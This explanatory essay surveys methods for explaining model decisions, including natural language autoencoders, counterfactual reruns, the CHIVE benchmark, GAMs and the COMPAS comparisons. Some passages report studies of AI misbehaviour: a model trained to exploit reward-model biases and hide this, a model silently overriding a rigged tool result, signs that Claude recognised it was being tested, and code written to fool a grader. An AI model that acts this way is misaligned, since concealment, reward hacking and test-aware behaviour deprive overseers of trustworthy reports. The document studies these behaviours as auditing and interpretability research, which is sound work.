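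Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reran a question to find out when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marked the correct option, and in the last it marked an incorrect one. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and ran the question again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced the model. Otherwise, the model would have been wrong anyway.

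### Why one rerun of a language model isn't enough

Unlike the lender's formula, a language model can give different outputs for the same text, because its output depends on a random draw. With the earlier probabilities for "The bank refused the" (70.5 per cent for "loan", 26 for "application" and 3.5 for "weather"), two runs will differ about 43 per cent of the time. So if an engineer changes "bank" to "landlord" and the output changes from "loan" to "application", that alone is very weak evidence that the word made a difference.

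For a single token, an engineer with access to the model can compare the probabilities directly instead of sampling. A full answer may contain hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before it, and there are far too many possible answers to list. In practice, engineers run the original and changed inputs many times and compare how often some property occurs, such as a refusal or a reply in Russian. Suppose it occurs in 70 of 100 runs with the original text and in 60 of 100 with the changed one. The standard error of that difference is nearly 7 percentage points, so the gap of 10 could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs of each version, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and the same gap would be convincing.

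Running one prompt many times measures an effect only for that wording and those sampling settings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a line in its instructions that offered a reward for even ones. Without that line the model always chose an odd number, and with it the model almost always chose an even one. But the proportion of even answers changed with the sampling settings and with small details of the prompt, including the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public service. To make a more general claim, an engineer also has to vary the wording.

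Counterfactual testing also requires knowing what to change. A loan application has three features, while a long conversation has thousands of tokens, and any combination of them might matter. The method works well for somebody who already suspects a cause, such as the black square, but somebody who has no idea why a model answered in Russian first needs a way to find possible causes.

### Turning activations into words

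Natural language autoencoders are mainly useful for finding possible causes of an output. They start from an activation, which is the full list of numbers a language model has computed at one position in the text after one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.

A modified copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives the activation in the place where a token's numbers would normally go, together with an instruction to describe it, and writes a few short paragraphs. A second copy, cut off after the layer in question, is the reconstructor. It sees only those paragraphs and has to produce the original list of numbers from them. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training tries to minimise the reconstruction loss:

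loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The double bars with the square mean: subtract the two lists number by number, square each difference and add up the squares. If an activation had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstructor produced 0.8 and 0.6, the loss would be 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. To judge whether that is good, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

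share of variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the average gave a loss of 0.32, the share in the two-number example would be 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.32 = 0.75. A share of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the text was no help. The autoencoders Anthropic built for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

In the first stage of training, both copies learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after reading text snippets and imagining what a model would be thinking about at the end of each. This brings the share to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions and the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from them. The more accurate the reconstruction, the higher the verbaliser's reward. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its earlier writing style. The loss doesn't require readable English, and some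 early runs without the first stage drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions have anything to do with what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model would normally complete with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. To test this they

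1. edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese";
2. ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, which gave two activations;
3. subtracted one from the other to get the direction from rabbit to mouse;
4. added a multiple of that direction to the model's real activation at the end of the line, and let the model continue.

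With a large enough multiple, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the successful lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on this model, but it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder for a different layer.

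The researchers changed the activation and the rhyme changed, which is good evidence that the activation influences the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model had a plan, because the edited text contains the word "mouse" and the direction might just make that word more likely wherever it could fit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognised this and ran a similar experiment on the odd-number task, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions. The model then gave more odd numbers, although the edit didn't mention them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the activation is causally connected to the choice, but point out that a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions and a tendency towards certain outputs would all respond to the edit in the same way.

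### Where the words go wrong

The description that correctly mentioned the rabbit also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the couplet. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which publicly announced the method, uses this as its example of an invented detail. Such details are common. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which restates Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64 per cent of claims about its theme, 28 per cent of those about particular people or things, and 24 per cent of those about finer details.

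The autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four of them and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in their descriptions. For a text stating that the real name of someone called Jonn Hart was Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description correctly identified the subject as a person's real name but gave the names Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. Some unsupported claims might still be correct, since the text might not mention something true about the model's own processing. Another language model, given only the descriptions, was still right 79 to 86 per cent of the time when asked about properties of the text, such as its topic or sentiment.

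A description can be this useful and this inaccurate because training rewards it for identifying an activation, and a false statement can do that. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that lists apologetic words the activation responds to, such as "sorry", and then says its purpose is to break bad news gently. The list may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the stated purpose, which is the actual explanation, could be false without making the reconstruction worse. If an engineer replaced the purpose with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the loss would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed activation.

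*How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this with an experiment on two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. One started from Claude's ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had made deliberately false. After training, the two autoencoders explained almost the same share of the variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6 per cent of the first one's claims were plausible, and 0.7 per cent of the second's. In a separate run, every starting summary included an added sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, which training removed within 100 steps. A falsehood can be very useful to the reconstructor if it varies with the text, but this sentence was the same for every activation and only took up space.

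Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims about the text from descriptions one at a time and found that losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than losing a false one. This suggests that more training should make descriptions more accurate. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's training runs, and in Lek and colleagues' runs on three open models it rose as reconstruction improved. False claims related to the text also helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to the general subject. *Train the Model, Not the Reader (2026)* uses a finer test that flips a single claim and measures how much the reconstruction worsens. It also finds cases where the reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim.

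Engineers can check an autoencoder's claims about the text by reading the text, but they want information the text doesn't contain, such as whether a hint caused an answer. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders provide this information for two open models, rerunning the models without the hint to establish whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe, a weighted sum of an activation's numbers trained to detect one property, could detect the hint's effect from the activation. The autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a reader could recover little about its role from them.

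Bazzani and Mossing had the same difficulty with their black squares. During the first 100 training steps, it became easier to judge from the descriptions whether the square had misled the model, but neither longer training nor a better design helped after that. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe result counts against this, at least for the models in that study, where the information was in the activation but was lost when the activation was translated into English. Qwen3-8B may be different. In either case, an engineer who wants to know whether a hint mattered should remove it and rerun the model.

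Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by having another language model reward statements that the text confirmed and penalise those it contradicted. Doing this for the last 50 training steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but when they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and evasive. The approach also can't directly correct claims about the model's internal reasoning, since the judging model has nothing to check them against.

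### What it costs, and how engineers use it

Computing Shapley values for a small credit model takes seconds on a laptop. For Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model, the second stage of autoencoder training alone took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Using the trained autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser writes around 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every position in a 10,000-token conversation at a single layer would take about 5 million tokens, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard as roughly the practical limit.

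Engineers can save money by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that this works only for some purposes. When a model had made up a fact, signs of this appeared at every position in the made-up passage, so averaging made them easier to find. When researchers had trained a model to keep a secret word, signs of the word appeared mostly at the start of its reply, and averaging obscured them.

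Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for themes that recur across neighbouring positions, since repeated claims are more often true. They treat what they find as a hypothesis and test it by another method, such as changing the prompt, searching the training data or drawing an attribution graph, which maps how a model's internal features influence one another. Šekrst and Geld object that a hypothesis about a rhyme is easy to test this way, but nobody has an independent record of the truth about a hidden goal or deliberate deception in a released model, and those are the cases for which Anthropic most wants the tool. This is a strong objection to accepting a description as proof. It has less force when the hypothesis predicts behaviour that an engineer can provoke, because the engineer can still run a counterfactual test.

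## Does understanding a model's decisions help engineers improve it?

Tracing an output to its cause helps engineers improve a model only if it reveals a fault they can fix. In the best-known example, from medicine, researchers learned of the fault from a simpler model than the one that had scored best.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. About one in ten patients died, and a hospital could use the predictions to admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but Caruana (2017) recalls in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that the researchers considered them unsafe to use on patients. They instead used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

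They were worried by the output of another method in the comparison, which writes its model as a list of readable rules. One rule lowered the predicted risk for pneumonia patients with asthma. These patients did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because they tended to seek help sooner and because hospitals considered them at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent them home.

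Accuracy scores did not reveal the problem because the test records came from patients who had received the same care. Suppose 5 in 100 asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 in 100 would die at home. The records show only the first rate, so a model that predicts 5 per cent scores higher than one that predicts 20 per cent. More records of the same kind would repeat the pattern. Correcting it would require records of asthma patients whom hospitals had sent home, and Caruana considers it unethical to collect them.

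Whether this is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the same model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual treatment. The model needs repair before doctors use it to choose the treatment.

Caruana argues that the neural network had probably learned the asthma pattern too, since the rule learner had, and that the researchers could perhaps have removed it. But they could not tell which other patterns of this kind the network had learned. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and Gehrke applied a generalised additive model (GAM) to the pneumonia problem. A GAM adds up a separate function of each feature, and engineers can draw each function as a graph. These graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease, two patterns that the rules from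 the 1990s had missed, according to a 2017 conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

An engineer who spots such a pattern in a GAM can edit the graph, for example by flattening the effect of asthma or forcing the predicted risk never to fall with age. But recognising that the pattern is wrong takes medical knowledge. To someone without that knowledge, a graph in which asthma lowers the risk looks as plausible as one in which being young lowers it.

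This is a strong case for models that engineers can read, but it gives much less support for explaining models they can't read. The researchers used a different model to infer what the neural network had learned, and never traced it in the network itself.

### English in, Russian out

Anthropic's engineers traced a fault inside a large model, Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. For example, a message about vodka got a reply in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues analyzed that conversation with a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's activations into English descriptions. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker writing in a second language. References to Russian appeared even before the word "vodka", which fits the finding that the model still replied in Russian when "vodka"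 was replaced with "champagne".

The researchers then looked at five conversations, each with a switch to a different language: Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, and almost never mentioned the other foreign languages. This comparison was necessary because autoencoders make so many false claims that a few references to Russian would mean little on their own.

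The belief was so persistent, and based on so little evidence, that the researchers suspected the training data. Chatbots are trained partly on prompts paired with good replies. If somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, the model would have learned to look for hints of a user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

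Two pieces of evidence, the champagne test and the faulty data, came from outside the autoencoder. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the faulty examples and see whether the switching stopped, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report doing this. They write that the data corroborated their hypothesis, whereas Anthropic's public announcement refers to training data "that caused this". The examples very likely did cause the switching, because training on them would teach exactly this behaviour, but the announcement is more definite than the evidence justifies.

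The autoencoder also helped with a fault that looked like dishonesty. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and an attribution graph of its internal features supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the answer itself. The distinction matters for the repair because a model that relies on its own arithmetic needs training to mention discrepancies, while one that plans to deceive its user has a much more serious problem.

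The engineers might have found these causes anyway. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues described four of the faults and behaviours from the autoencoder paper to two older Claude models and asked for the five most likely causes, ten times each. Both models predated the autoencoder paper, so they could not have memorised its answers. Claude Opus 4.1 included the mistranslated data in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six. For the other three cases, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least eight times out of ten.

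The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. An engineer with three plausible causes also still has to find out which one is right. For the language fault, that would have been fairly easy. An engineer who sees the model answer English prompts in Russian can search the training data for English prompts with Russian replies. The search would also return legitimate translation requests, so the engineer would have to read some of the results, but it requires no access to activations.

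### Finding a planted motive

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether an auditor can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

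The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, the agent had to find the cause of all the odd behaviour, not just the chocolate. The cause was that the model had learned about faults in reward models and was exploiting them. The agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an autoencoder and no access to the training data, and in under 3 per cent with other tools.

That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditor still fails about six times out of seven. Anthropic calls the model a toy and interprets the result cautiously. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive. An engineer auditing a model without a particular suspicion would not know which layer to choose.

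Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the Oxford documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. The autoencoder did not help these agents and, if anything, distracted them. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they assumed that the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there. The autoencoder raised their success rate but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found, so it mainly helped them connect behaviours they had already seen.

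Planted faults may also be unusually easy to detect from a model's activations. Training a model on a narrow secret tends to leave traces of that secret even in unrelated conversations, so an auditor can look for concepts that are active inside the model but absent from the text. This rarely helps with ordinary mistakes, because their cause is usually visible in the prompt.

### Ordinary mistakes

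To test explanation tools on ordinary mistakes, Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the autoencoder paper, so they had no obvious reason to want a bad result. CHIVE has four steps:

1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
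2. Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. Have an independent judge, also a language model, score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One investigation examined an error that Google's Gemma-3-27B made about a function called randomNum. The function multiplied a random fraction by its first number, rounded down and added the second. For the numbers 10 and 2, it returns something between 2 and 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The code labelled the two numbers "max" and "min". When the agent investigating the error renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had evidently relied on the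 names instead of following the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a prediction test. An agent saw the conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read activations: the natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), or a sparse autoencoder (which breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a label in words).

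The scores below cover 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that an agent rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect prediction would score 1.

| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
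| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool worked better than reading the conversation. The tools made practically no difference for Opus and GPT-5.5, and two of the tools clearly made Gemini worse. Trying different numbers of tool calls didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions. The result was the same on a second model, Qwen3-8B.

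The agents did take the tools' output into account. In one case, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. From the conversation alone, the agent estimated a 0.50 probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't, so the agent correctly lowered its estimate to 0.25.

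In another case the descriptions misled the agent. A user asked what kinds of goals Twitch streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions at that point were full of famous streamers, so the agent decided that changing the default would make no difference. In fact, changing it eliminated the behaviour.

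These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The descriptions mostly made the agent more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones. The descriptions nearly always covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. In a sample of 479 true claims, the autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only 3. They contained vaguer hints for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, and adding these hints to the prediction from the conversation improved the score by 0.001.

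An engineer might also ask the model itself about its decisions. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on CHIVE's results to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved a lot, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. In a separate comparison of two small models trained on the same data, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. So there was no evidence that a model has information about the causes of its own behaviour that an outsider can't learn.

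### How far the result carries over

Anthropic uses tools of this kind when it assesses models before release, and Karvonen and colleagues discuss in a blog post what their result means for that work. In their test, anybody could find the right answer by editing the prompt and rerunning the model, but Anthropic mostly uses the tools where no such check exists. The test also covered simpler behaviours, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. A model that writes code to fool its grader may represent what it is doing more clearly internally, which would make its activations easier to interpret. The assessments also often describe what a model believed, not what it would have done under other conditions.

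The researchers partly answer that last point. A statement that a model regarded its way around a restriction as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it thought otherwise. That is a causal claim, and the researchers conclude that these tools provide only suggestive evidence for such claims. They also note that most published assessments don't compare the tools with simply reading the conversation, so it's hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

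In a comment on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a co-author, giving a personal view, calls the test fair and says that the result lowered their opinion of the tools, but that they had never expected the tools to be most useful here. They had higher hopes for cases where experiments on the prompt are nearly impossible, such as when a model refrains from seriously harming somebody because it recognises a safety test. To check this by experiment, engineers would need a scenario that could pass for real life and gives the model a chance to do serious harm.

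This is a reasonable defence of continuing the research, but a weak reason to trust the tools in those harder cases now, since the only evidence for trusting them would be their success in easier ones.

### Engineers and their charts

Even when an explanation is correct, an engineer still has to interpret it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with census data and a model that predicted whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars. Each participant had either charts of Shapley values from the SHAP package or the graphs of a GAM. The researchers had built six common problems into the task, most of them faults in the data, and each participant found between two and three on average.

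To create one of the faults, the researchers changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. Missing values are often filled in with the average, and here it caused a sharp spike in predicted income at 38. Four of the 11 participants became suspicious. Another saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

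In a survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues gave some participants false charts, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users. The study, which Caruana worked on, supports the case for GAMs, but it also shows that people don't always read a readable model carefully.

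Neither part of the study had a group without explanations. A follow-up did. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model trained on the same census data, with the same fault at age 38:

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No ready-made explanations | 59% | 19.7 minutes |
| GAM graphs | 44% | 3.9 minutes |
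| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 minutes |
| Microsoft's interactive dashboard (GAM) | 41% | 3.3 minutes |
| Google's interactive tool (SHAP) | 42% | 4.6 minutes |

Each question had five possible answers, two of which the researchers counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40 per cent. The groups with explanation tools scored only slightly higher, though they weren't guessing. Many chose a wrong answer that the charts made look obviously right.

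The result doesn't show that engineers are better off without explanations. People in the first group could make their own charts, and their hints included code for some of those charts. Many also wrote code and read documentation. They didn't have a finished picture that allowed them to stop after four minutes. Kaur and colleagues blame satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough. They had hoped that interactive tools would counter it, but these tools took more effort than the static charts and produced no better answers.

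Evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. In the 2020 study, more experienced data scientists were less easily misled by false charts, but in the 2024 study experience made no clear difference. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that novices use explanation tools out of curiosity, while experts care more about efficiency and are more cautious.

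Engineers' own opinions of the tools, such as the mostly favourable ones that Moshkovitz and colleagues collected, are therefore hard to rely on. The experiments used charts of tabular data, so the percentages don't carry over to people who read an autoencoder's descriptions. Those readers are probably more tempted to stop early, since a fluent English sentence is easier to read than a chart.

### What to try first

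None of these studies measured improvement directly. To do so, researchers would have to give two teams the same faulty model, let only one team use explanation tools, and compare the repaired models. Instead, researchers scored a report in the auditing game, predictions in CHIVE, and answers to questions in the census experiments. The available evidence mostly supports starting with ordinary tests and the training data, which is consistent with Joshua Kroll's argument for validating what a system does over understanding its mechanism.

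Testing can show that something affects a model's decision. A full CHIVE investigation costs about two dollars in fees for the investigating model and needs no access to activations. But engineers who know what triggers a fault still have to fix it. A programmer can avoid Gemma's mistake by renaming two variables, while Google's engineers would have to change the model, perhaps by training it on functions with misleading names, and then check that the change had not made something else worse.

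The training data is a good place to look because many faults start there, including the asthma pattern, the Russian replies and the planted motive. An analyst could have found the asthma pattern in the 1990s with a simple table of deaths among patients with and without asthma. But an analyst could make thousands of such tables from hospital records, and nobody made the equivalent one for heart disease. A GAM shows the effect of every feature whether or not anybody suspects it, which is an advantage over testing and searching the training data. Autoencoders offer something similar for language models, but with many false claims mixed in. Engineers who build on somebody else's open model often can't inspect its training data, so their only options are testing the model and examining its activations.

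Reading activations is most valuable where testing itself distorts the result. In one of Anthropic's tests, which checks whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, the autoencoder found signs in 16 per cent of cases that Claude recognised it was being tested, although Claude never said so. In ordinary conversations on Claude's website, the figure was under 1 per cent. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic, the signs became less frequent or stayed the same, as one would expect if the readings were at least roughly right. The readings don't establish that recognising the test made Claude behave better, but an engineer can act on them without settling that question. If references to a test keep appearing in the descriptions, a good result is less reliable, and the engineer can build a more realistic scenario and run the test again.

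## Could a simpler model do the same job?

The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s couldn't read their neural network, so they used a simpler model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that this should be normal practice wherever a model's mistakes can seriously harm people. She writes that post-hoc explanations are never completely faithful to the model, and that unreadable models are often no more accurate than readable ones.

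### The case against explaining afterwards

Rudin mainly means explanations in which a second, simpler model imitates the first. A perfect imitation could replace the original, so if the lender still needs the original, the imitation must differ from it on some applicants. If the two agree on 90 per cent of applicants, a refused applicant can't tell whether they are among the other 10 per cent.

A model that imitates another very accurately may still rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them after allowing for age and criminal history. It concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. But the formula used only three age groups, so it ignored age differences between people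 from 25 to 45, and COMPAS seems to depend on age in a more complicated way. Because age and race are correlated in the data, an effect of age may have appeared in the formula as an effect of race. COMPAS may therefore not use race at all, although its errors still fall unequally on black and white defendants.

This is a good reason to distrust imitations, but Rudin's conclusion that "Explanations must be wrong" goes too far. For example, the refused applicant would have got the loan with no missed payment and an income of 48,000 euros. This counterfactual is entirely true of the lender's formula. An engineer could get an equally true statement about a huge neural network by running the network itself. Rudin objects that the lender doesn't know which of the possible changes would be easiest for a particular applicant. That makes counterfactuals incomplete, but it doesn't make them unfaithful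 to the model.

Incomplete explanations can still do harm. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to factor that in themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about this omission, which they would see at once if they could read the formula.

### The supposed trade-off

People often assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* describes a frequent trade-off between performance and explainability in machine learning, especially in neural networks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, drew the trade-off as a smooth curve in a 2016 call for research proposals. Rudin points out that the curve wasn't based on data and that its axes had no units.

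Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth applies mostly to tabular data, meaning rows of named variables such as income and missed payments. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the accuracy of different methods differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The researchers improved accuracy much more by reading their models to find and correct mistakes in the data. The most accurate models they found used only a few meaningful variables.

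In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, held a contest in which entrants had to build an unreadable model to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model that performed as well as the others, and won a prize.

These are Rudin's own projects, and a specialist in readable models is likely to choose problems that suit such models and to build them unusually well. COMPAS is a better test because its scores and the defendants' later records are public, so other researchers have repeated the comparison.

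### COMPAS against a few rules

The COMPAS data come from Broward County, Florida, and cover people whom the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used 6,907 of these records. Rudin was one of the researchers. They wrote a program called CORELS that searches for the best short list of if-then rules, and asked it to predict who would face a new charge within two years. One of its lists reads:

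1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

When the researchers allowed only age and prior offences, CORELS found an even shorter list:

1. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
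2. Otherwise, if the person is under 25 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS chooses the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The researchers set λ, the penalty for each extra rule, at 0.005. A rule was therefore included only if it corrected the predictions for at least 0.5% of the training set, or about 31 of 6,217 people. They trained on nine tenths of the records and tested on the remaining tenth, doing this ten times with a different test tenth each time. The lists varied slightly between rounds, so the accuracy below is an average over ten similar lists.

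Julia Dressel and Hany Farid did a similar comparison in 2018 with logistic regression. Their simplest model used two variables, age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019) reports their accuracy figures. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the exercise on 1,000 of the Broward County cases.

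| Comparison | COMPAS | Simpler model | Inputs to the simpler model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angelino and colleagues | 66.0% | 66.5% | Age, sex, prior offences |
| Dressel and Farid | 65.4% | 66.6% | Seven characteristics |
| Dressel and Farid | 65.4% | Almost the same as COMPAS | Age, prior convictions |
| Lin and colleagues | 65% | 68% | Sex, age, charge, adult and juvenile record |

COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, many of which come from a questionnaire. If staff enter each one wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3 per cent for a model with three inputs.

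The comparison is weaker evidence against complex models than it looks, because COMPAS isn't really one. According to Rudin, experts designed its formula without machine learning, and people could probably follow it if the company published it. Angelino and colleagues ran a fairer test of complexity. They compared CORELS with eight other methods, including random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy.

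None of these methods is very accurate, though. About 46 per cent of the people in the data faced a new charge, so predicting "no new charge" for everybody would be right 54 per cent of the time. Accuracy can also hide differences that matter. Only 11 per cent were rearrested for violent crime. COMPAS and Lin and colleagues' logistic regression both predicted this with 89 per cent accuracy, but so would a model that predicted no rearrests.

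An agency with limited places for supervision needs to know who is most at risk. A list of yes-or-no rules can't rank people, but other readable models can. Using data from a southwestern state, Lin and colleagues added ten further facts about each person, such as employment and drug use, to a logistic regression model, which remained a weighted sum. The additions barely changed its accuracy but improved its ranking. The half of the group with the highest risk scores included 80 per cent of those who later returned to prison, compared with 74 per cent for the state's existing tool.

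### Why a short list can keep up

Suppose 100 people have identical records and 60 of them reoffend. A model that uses only the records has to make the same prediction for all 100, so it can be right about at most 60 of them. A rule list reaches that limit by predicting that they will all reoffend, and a network with a billion parameters can't do any better. When outcomes depend heavily on things that nobody recorded, many different models come close to the same limit.

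Researchers call the models near the limit the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. For a given dataset, the set contains

every model whose error ≤ the best model's error + ε

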